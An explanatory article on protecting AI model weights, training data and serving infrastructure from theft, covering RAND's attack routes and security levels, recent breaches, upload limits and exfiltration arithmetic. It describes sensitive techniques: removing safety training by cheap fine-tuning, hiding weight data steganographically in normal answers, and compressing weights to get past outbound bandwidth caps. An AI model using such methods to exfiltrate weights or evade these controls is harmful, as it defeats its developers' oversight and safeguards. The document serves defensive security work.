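# Security of AI model weights, training data and inference infrastructure against intrusion

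## What an attacker would steal or alter, and how it is protected

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs fit a body of example data, called the training data. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. AI model security is the part of computer security concerned with protecting the weights, the training data and the serving infrastructure, which is the chips, networks and software that load a model and answer users' requests. An attacker may want to copy, alter or disable any of these.

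Most of the defences come from ordinary computer security and are decades old. They are somewhat awkward to apply to model weights, and following one model through its life cycle is the easiest way to see why.

### From raw data to an answered request

A company building a chatbot starts by gathering web pages, licensed books, program code, and conversations that contractors write to order. Outsiders have considerable influence over this training data. Anyone whose web page is included contributes a tiny part, and the supplier of a whole dataset contributes a large part. The company's own data engineers can read and change all of it.

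Software then cleans the text and cuts it into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work on. Training processes these tokens in large batches and repeatedly updates the weights. Because chips break, the machines periodically save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights. Hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment in July 2026. Each checkpoint is another file worth stealing, and both the project's researchers and the machines' administrators can open it. AI agents working for the researchers may have the same access, and Guo and Tomlinson count such agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

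The company then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It chooses one version, and someone approves it for release. Guo and Tomlinson want a human sign-off at this point because a loose process can put the wrong model into service by accident. After approval, the company copies the weight file to the serving machines, which perform inference, meaning they run the trained model.

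A user's request reaches a gateway, which checks the account and passes the request to a machine that has the weights loaded. The model produces its answer token by token, and the gateway sends it back, often after filtering and logging it. The user has access only to the input and output text. Engineers who maintain the serving machines can often access the weights, and people with access to the logs can read what users typed.

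When the company rents its machines, a data-centre operator is also involved. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma": users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from tampering, and operators have to worry that one customer's code will attack them or their other customers.

### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson sort the machines into four zones, a layout they adapt from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers.

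The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic for training and inference. Fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and other networks connect the racks, so thousands of chips can work on one model. While the model runs, its weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory, which is in the same package as the chip.

The data storage zone holds raw data, tokens, checkpoints and finished weights when no chip is using them. Much of the raw data goes into object storage, a simple system that stores and retrieves items by a unique label and can grow to exabytes (millions of terabytes).

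The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world. Users and administrators log in through it, and it usually contains the gateway and the data transfer nodes, which move bulk data in and out. It does more work and is more exposed than the access zone of a supercomputer centre, because it receives a stream of outside requests and fetches outside data.

Administrators use the management zone to set up the other three zones, control who has an account, assign jobs to machines and decide what is logged. Security staff also work in this zone, watching for intruders. Through it, administrators can reach each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that can restart the server, replace its firmware and control how it boots, independently of the main operating system. An intruder who takes over the management zone may therefore never need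 to attack the computing zone directly.

The map covers only the computing environment. NIST is addressing the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff in separate work. The zones represent functions more than places. A gateway may sit inside the computing zone when AI agents need it there, and one training run may spread over several data centres, where an eavesdropper could tap the long cables between them.

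### Why weights are an unusual secret

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that a model's weights are the product of computing, collected and processed data, and algorithmic work, so a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Training a closed model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Copying the weight file costs next to nothing, and the owner still has the original afterwards.

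The size of a large model makes its weights somewhat harder to steal. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fill a terabyte. An engineer can memorise an idea for a better training method but not a terabyte of weights, although the weights would fit easily on a portable disk.

A greater difficulty is that weights must be in usable form whenever the model runs. The accelerators fetch them from memory again for each new token of an answer. A popular model also runs around the clock in many copies, and each set of machines running a copy holds the full weights in usable form.

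### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

The clearest gain from stealing a model's weights is the ability to run the model without its safeguards. Some of the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon are gateway filters, logs and account bans, which are outside the weights and so aren't stolen with them. The rest come from training the model to refuse, which is encoded in the weights. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can undo this. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), researchers needed one rented GPU and about $200 to bypass the safety features of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released openly. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them.

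Llama 2 is an old model, so the $200 figure does not indicate what it would cost to strip the safeguards from a current one. The accompanying argument is less dated. A thief keeps the copy for good and the developer cannot patch it, so a safeguard inside the weights would have to hold against every fine-tuning method invented later. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that a stolen model may carry none of its developer's mitigations.

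Beyond that, the gains depend on the thief. Banerjee lists the options in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an admittedly hasty blog post. The list is sensible, but it is one person's reasoning, not evidence of what thieves do. An unreleased model may be the most valuable target, because a state could use it for its own AI research. A thief might instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more but then doubts it, because the weights lose much of their value if openly available models are only a couple of months behind. Someone with strong views about open software might publish the weights.

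A stolen weights file reveals the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. While the developer builds later versions, the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief can improve it. However, Banerjee adds that an intruder skilled enough to get the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

A shortage of chips hampers thieves who want to sell a stolen model to the public much more than a small group that wants it for itself. Selling it would take a large fleet of accelerators, and the thief would be competing on price with a developer who has a larger fleet. Public sale would also make the theft easier to discover. Banerjee suggests training a model to react to a secret phrase, so that its developer can recognise it on someone else's website. A small group needs far fewer chips, since one server with eight recent data-centre chips can hold a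 terabyte of weights.

Criminals also steal the use of models without taking the weights. They use stolen login tokens to run models on a victim's account and resell the access, which security firms call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

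### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these harms by the property that the attacker damages. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only the right people can read something. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces of Notion, a software company.

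Integrity means that nobody has changed anything without permission. In July 2026, intruders reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a site where people download public models. The intruders might also have altered models that others would go on to use, which would have been worse than the loss of the data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of such tampering.

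Availability means that the service works when people need it. An attacker can threaten it by sending a model inputs that demand as much computation as possible, which Guo and Tomlinson list among the denial-of-service threats to inference. A model can lose one property and keep the others. For example, it still answers normally after someone quietly steals its weights.

### Keys and signatures

Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling data so that only someone with a key can unscramble it. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble. The usual method, AES, is fast enough for terabytes of data, and a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to try. Instead of guarding a terabyte of data, the company then has to guard a 32-byte key, which is short enough for a person to memorise with some effort.

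Then there is the matter of getting the key to the other end. Public-key cryptography deals with this by giving each side a private number and a public one. The Diffie–Hellman method of key agreement shows how, here with toy numbers:

- Two machines agree, in the open, on the numbers 5 and 23.
- One picks the secret 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
- The other picks the secret 3, works out 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10.
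- The first machine computes 10⁷ and the second 17³. Divided by 23, both leave 14, and that is their shared key.

An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 but neither secret. The secrets are quick to find when the numbers are this small, but there is no publicly known practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when the numbers are well chosen and more than 600 digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same exchange with a different kind of arithmetic and shorter numbers. RSA, another public-key method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break all of these, which is why people are now moving to post-quantum methods.

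Digital signatures use a key pair to protect a file's integrity. The signer's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, or hash, which is completely different if a single bit of the file changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and only the holder of the private key can make a signature that passes.

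Engineers speak of encryption at rest (on a disk), in transit (over a network) and in use (while a chip computes). A weight file goes through all of these conditions on its way into service. In a typical arrangement it might go like this:

1. When the company approves the model, a release machine computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with the company's private key.
2. The storage system generates a random AES key and encrypts the terabyte with it. A separate key server keeps the AES key. Someone who walks off with the disks has only noise.
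3. A serving machine in another building requests the file. The two machines run a key agreement, check each other's signatures so that no impostor can sit between them, and encrypt the transfer with a fresh key. Someone tapping the cable records noise as well.
4. The serving machine proves its identity to the key server, receives the AES key and decrypts the file. It computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the company's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the check fails and the machine does not load the model.
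5. The weights go into the accelerators' memory in readable form, and the model starts answering.

Ordinary encryption does not protect data while the chips are using it, because they must read it in decrypted form, and an administrator or intruder with full control of the serving machine can read it too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates it from the machine's operator in a part of the processor called a secure enclave. The key server is also a weak point, because an intruder who can impersonate a serving machine gets the decryption key as well as the encrypted file.

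A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the company signed. If somebody tampered with the training data before then, the company has signed the tampered model, and every later signature check will pass.

### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, that finding needs qualifying because of the intrusion at Fireworks.

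Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9, after an inquiry with outside investigators, it reported that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company's wording as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks has not publicly confirmed that anyone copied out the weights, which came from customers' accounts on its hosting service. The 2025 finding that no theft of a leading developer's finished model had been publicly confirmed appears to have still held in early December 2026.

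It is hard to know how much that shows. A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it, confirms it and discloses it, and it can be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then about a month later issued a notice that included weights. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet, since, as Banerjee notes, being found out would harm it diplomatically.

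## Ways into an AI company's systems, and who could use them

A thief could steal a model's weights by exploiting a flaw in the software of a server that runs the model, tricking an engineer out of a password, bribing an engineer or walking off with a disk. Blocking one of these routes does almost nothing to block the others. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND listed 38 such routes and estimated how likely each is to work for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

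RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists, and searched news reports, technical papers and official documents for real cases. It listed an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without such evidence, it still listed a route if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of real cases that are not public. RAND considered only the copying of weights, so it left out attacks with other aims, such as poisoning training data.

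### The nine categories of route

Four of the routes involve running the attacker's own code on the company's machines. This usually requires a flaw in the software, and an old one is often enough. The intruders who stole from the password manager LastPass started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. RAND treats finding one or two zero-days as a different route from having a steady supply, which mostly only states have. China, for example, has a law requiring people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker.

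Another four ways in use somebody's real login. An attacker can trick a person into revealing a password, guess it, find it in published code, or start from a minor account and work up to a powerful one. Uber's intruder in 2022 got in using only deceptive messages to staff, which defeated even the second step of the login. Misuse of internal credentials was also the first thing Fireworks noticed in October 2026.

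RAND lists four ways an attacker can break the system that checks logins instead of stealing a login. During the SolarWinds campaign, intruders forged the tokens that prove users' identity to Microsoft's cloud.

An intruder can bypass the defences through a wrong setting, a forgotten copy or a neglected way of logging in. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, keys and backups of employees' computers, because an access token covered more than they intended. An old training checkpoint that nobody remembers is an obvious danger to the security of model weights.

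Five routes are specific to AI, including flaws in the software that trains and serves models, prompts that induce a model to run harmful code, and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. In December 2022, someone replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, with a malicious one that took data from the machines that installed it.

Attackers can reach data or networks that seem out of reach through wiretaps, side channels or malware carried into an unconnected network on a USB stick. The security firm ESET counted 17 sets of malware built for such crossings over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Unintended communication also occurs on networks that are supposed to be unconnected. One expert told RAND that it happened about 300 times a year on the Secret and Top Secret networks that test for it.

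Seven routes are physical, ranging from leaving infected USB sticks in a car park to a military takeover. Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country.

Three routes go through suppliers. Intruders stole customers' financial details from the American retailer Target after breaking into its heating and air conditioning contractor. Breaches at suppliers have also exposed AI companies' training data.

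The last five categories target people and institutions: bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, applying leverage to the organisation, and obtaining access that the organisation approves. The categories can overlap. For example, Yahoo News reported in 2019 that a mechanic working as a Dutch mole had plugged in a USB device as part of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. RAND lists the case under physical access, but it also required recruiting the mechanic.

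These cases are good evidence that the techniques work, but weaker evidence about AI companies, because most of the victims were banks, retailers, software firms and governments, and none of the cases ended in the theft of a model. Some of RAND's other examples, especially of attacks on hardware, are laboratory demonstrations. RAND says that real attacks through the AI-specific routes are scarce, which it attributes to the field being young rather than to the systems being safe.

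### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND groups attackers into five classes by the resources available to a single operation. It calls these classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
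| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own tools | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Large attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
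| OC5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The figures are rough upper limits, and a state can also run a cheap operation. RAND thinks the leading countries can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3, since one disgruntled researcher has little in common with ten hackers who have a million dollars to spend. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the controls only partly overlap.

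A security level is a claim about who will fail. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunists, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state services. The wording for SL5 is weaker: it is a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. RAND then suggests minimum controls for each level, on top of those for the levels below:

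- SL1 is ordinary good practice. Staff log in with a second factor, update their software fairly often and keep a log of who opened what.
- At SL2 the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. Staff use hardware security keys for sensitive work, and outsiders review the defences.
- At SL3 even authorised people reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and there are two independent layers of security.
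- At SL4 the company stops trusting software at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, confidential computing protects the weights in use, and there are four independent layers.
- At SL5 the weights are on a completely isolated network except when the company needs them in production. Everyone who enters has supervision, and there are eight independent layers.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A draft SL5 standard has since appeared.

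### How the experts scored the routes

The experts rated each route for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 for 20–40 percent, a 3 for 40–60 percent, a 4 for 60–80 percent and a 5 for more than 80 percent. Here is one route from each category:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
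| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a code flaw in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Making a model run code with a crafted prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching an unconnected network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
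| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs score above 1 on only ten of the 38 routes and never above 3. The top state operations score 5 on twenty. Nine routes in the full table score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state classes, though RAND puts the number at eight in its text. These routes include armed break-ins, getting an agent hired and reading secrets from side channels. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

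The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, and about physical attacks, suppliers and spies, and especially about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. Opinions on rebuilding a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

The disagreement carries over to the security levels. Experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but argued over details of SL3. On the levels above SL3, some thought the SL3 controls were already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. Both groups were assessing the same controls, so a company that announces SL4 will satisfy some experts and not others.

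### Reading the scores

Experts estimated these probabilities rather than measuring them. RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, facing the most capable attacker in each class. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them.

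A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a company has a 60–80 percent chance of losing its model. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, all three work about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An attack with a 15 percent chance of success scores only a 1, but at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Real attempts on the same company are not independent, but RAND also makes the general point that many attempts raise the odds.

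RAND uses these scores to decide which controls belong at which level. It generally places a control at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route in question, which treats a chance of up to 20 percent as if it were close to zero. For example, crime syndicates score 1 on armed break-ins, yet RAND's only real-world example is a robbery in Chicago in which thieves overpowered a data centre's guard and took some servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The score may still be right, since it also reflects whether attackers would be willing to take the risk, but few companies with a valuable model would want to rely on that.

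RAND thinks the scores may be too low for states. Many of the national security experts told it that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never became public. The age of the scores is also a problem, because RAND marked seven routes as liable to change very quickly (social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific routes), and AI systems have since begun to carry out intrusions themselves.

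The table is most useful for comparison. A security team can use it to choose a defensible order for fixes and to spot neglected categories. The table cannot measure how safe a company is or how much a new control would cut the risk.

### One weight file and three thieves

Take an imaginary company with a terabyte of weights on its servers.

A lone criminal in OC2 has a few weeks and up to $10,000. For about $400 a month, they can rent a phishing service that uses a fake login page to get past ordinary two-step logins. This may well work at an SL1 company, where the score for social engineering is 4. At SL2, hardware security keys stop the attack because these small devices respond only to the genuine site. An engineer who falls for the fake page gives away a password, but the criminal can't log in without the key.

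A researcher who works on the model already has a security key, so requiring one does not stop an insider. The SL3 control against insiders is a restricted interface. Researchers can run experiments on the model and see the results, but the interface has no function for exporting the weights file, and exceptions need a colleague's approval. RAND also wants fewer people to have access. Some of its experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

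A state service running an OC4 operation may have enough zero-days to defeat the interface, the monitoring software and the approval system in turn, or it may recruit two employees, one to make the request and one to approve it. SL4 therefore uses hardware to limit how much data can leave the storage system. Even an intruder who controls all the software can then steal the file only slowly, which gives the security team more time to notice. RAND would expect SL4 to be inadequate if the same state made the file one of its top priorities.

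### Documented cases at AI companies

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Journalists described both as leaks, not break-ins, which may be why Bengio and colleagues did not count them as thefts. The two best-documented thefts by people at leading AI companies involved secrets other than weights.

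The insider case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres, as Courthouse News reports. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 and, prosecutors said, uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

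In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade-secret convictions stood (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

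Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000.

The stolen documents, copied over almost a year, concerned AI chips and data centres. No report of the case mentions weights, and a restricted interface around a weight file would not have prevented the theft. The case is solid evidence that one employee can remove valuable secrets from a company with a large security staff, but after the August ruling it offers little support for claims of spying by a state.

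In early 2023, a hacker from outside OpenAI got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account is based on two anonymous sources.

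OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Employees learned of it in April 2023, but it did not become public until July 2024.

Both thieves took know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across documents, chats and people's heads. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how attackers might get it. The new report lists 44 routes, most of them familiar from the earlier one. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning secrets obtained through people. Know-how can also leak without hacking, for example when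 an employee says too much at a conference.

Unlike a stolen model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

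Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the secret that their work requires. OpenAI's intruder would have found less to read on a compartmentalised forum. The drawback is that researchers also learn less from one another. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

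## Moving stolen weights out of a data centre

An intruder who can read the weights on a serving machine still has to get them out, usually over the network. The weights are far larger than the passwords, emails and customer records that hackers usually take, so the company may notice the transfer before it ends.

Let S be the size of the file, c the factor by which the thief can shrink it, and R the amount of data that can leave each day without anyone noticing. The exfiltration then takes T days, where

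T = S / (c × R)

One trillion weights at 16 bits each fill 2 terabytes. A thief who moves out 2 gigabytes a day needs 1,000 days to take them all, and the model may be worth little by then. If the thief can compress the file 16-fold, the theft takes about 62 days.

A longer transfer also gives the company more chances to detect it. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a day, the thief has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing the 1,000-day transfer, but slightly better than even odds of finishing the 62-day one.

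### Upload limits

An upload limit caps R, and RAND wants one built into hardware from SL4 upwards. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), on the grounds that the size of the weights might make them much easier to secure than most files. If only 10 gigabytes of data leave a building, an intruder can have sent out at most 10 gigabytes of weights, however they broke in.

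Anthropic introduced preliminary controls on outbound traffic in May 2025, along with its model Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the controls restrict traffic out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses unusually high bandwidth. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being caught, even after breaking most of its other defences. It gave no figure for the limits. In its longer report, Anthropic describes the control as experimental and says that it may eventually have to move weights onto networks with no outside connection. Setting limits also made the company trace where its data was going, which helped it to detect intrusions.

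Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It put nation-state attackers out of scope, although they can wait for a slow transfer to finish.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, goes further by calling for hardware that caps the outflow of data from "weight enclaves". These are isolated groups of servers with direct access to the weights, unlike secure enclaves, which are inside processors. The cap would hold even if nobody detected the theft. Any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

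The draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives no number for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. They also assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. This is plausible for their main case, a company that uses its best models internally to do AI research. Such a company can save bandwidth by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by having the model plan experiments that weaker models outside carry out.

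### When the answers are as large as the model

A public chatbot is much harder to protect this way. If it produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 2 bytes each, its normal output is about 2 terabytes a day, the same size as the model in the example. A limit high enough for customers to receive their answers would also let a thief who controlled the whole outgoing channel send the model out in a day.

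An intruder could leak model weights gradually by hiding small amounts of data in normal traffic. On the forum LessWrong, where Greenblatt also published *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader imagined an intruder hiding 128 bytes in every user session. A 0.64-terabyte model would take about 550 months to leak at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion. A reply said that a leading company's normal outflow is roughly on the scale of its best model's weights, and that upload limits depend on this assumption unless the company adopts more exotic methods.

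One such method is to compress the answers before they cross the limit and unpack them on less protected machines outside. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). They used a small language model to predict each next token and gave likelier tokens shorter codes. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, while encoding a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 without any prediction takes 16.6 bits, or roughly 2 bytes. After they fine-tuned the small model on similar conversations, the text shrank to about a tenth of its size with no loss. The general-purpose compressor gzip reduced it only to 77 percent.

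The method is fragile because the machines at both ends must compute identical probabilities, and a tiny numerical difference can garble everything after it. It also gives less protection than it seems to, because a thief can compress the weights too. Compressing the answers tenfold would cut the daily allowance from 2 terabytes to 200 gigabytes, so a thief using all of it would need ten days to move the weights out. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce that to 15 hours.

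Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much tighter arrangement, in which a large model answers only yes or no to questions from a smaller model outside the limit. With ten answers, or 10 bits, Claude Haiku solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had originally failed and the larger Claude Opus had solved, depending on the test. These results overstate the method's benefit, because Haiku often improved nearly as much when it answered its own questions, and Opus could refer to the correct solutions when it answered. The arrangement is untested on open-ended work such as writing or advice.

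### Shrinking the stolen file

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but usually by no more than about fourfold, because the compressed model has to stay fast and accurate. A thief can compress the model further, accept a badly damaged copy, and repair it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller the file can be made this way.

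Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a shared codebook. It then encodes the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the file, they trained the model on ordinary text to repair it, using 1 billion tokens for a model with 1.5 billion weights but only 50 million tokens for one with 7 billion weights. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns about 25 percent. Compression is measured relative to 16 bits per weight.

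| Model | Bits per weight | Shrinkage | MMLU before | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The best result is the 1.15-bit version of the small model, which lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The exam score doesn't reflect all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token, on geometric average, only about two-thirds of the probability that the original did.

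The larger model did worse, perhaps because it received a twentieth as much repair training. At 3 bits per weight, an existing compression method worked just as well, so the new method's advantage is at more extreme compression.

Brown and colleagues suggest that compression might reach 160-fold on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, because the compressed weights stayed close to the originals. They did not repair the compressed model or test it on any task, so the figure is more a reason for concern than a measured result. These ratios also can't be multiplied by the savings a company has already made. If the serving machines hold the weights at 8 bits each, a 14-fold reduction from 16 bits makes the file only 7 times smaller.

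### The odds of an undetected theft

Brown and colleagues modelled an attack on a public AI service to see how compression affects the theft of weights. The thief already controls a serving machine and can read the weights, but cannot carry anything out of the building. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. For instance, the choice between two equally natural words can encode one bit. The thief collects the answers through accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

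The daily outflow R is then the product of three things: the data that an average user receives, the number of accounts the thief controls, and the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of up to a tenth. Their model has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes, and they assume 32-fold compression. (They write the ratio as a fraction, 1/32, and multiply by it.) Their upper estimates give these times:

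| What an average user receives each day | Hidden outflow per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the daily chance of detection is p, a thief who needs T days to move the weights out succeeds with probability (1 − p) raised to the power T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent. At that rate, compression raises the chance of success for the text service from 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

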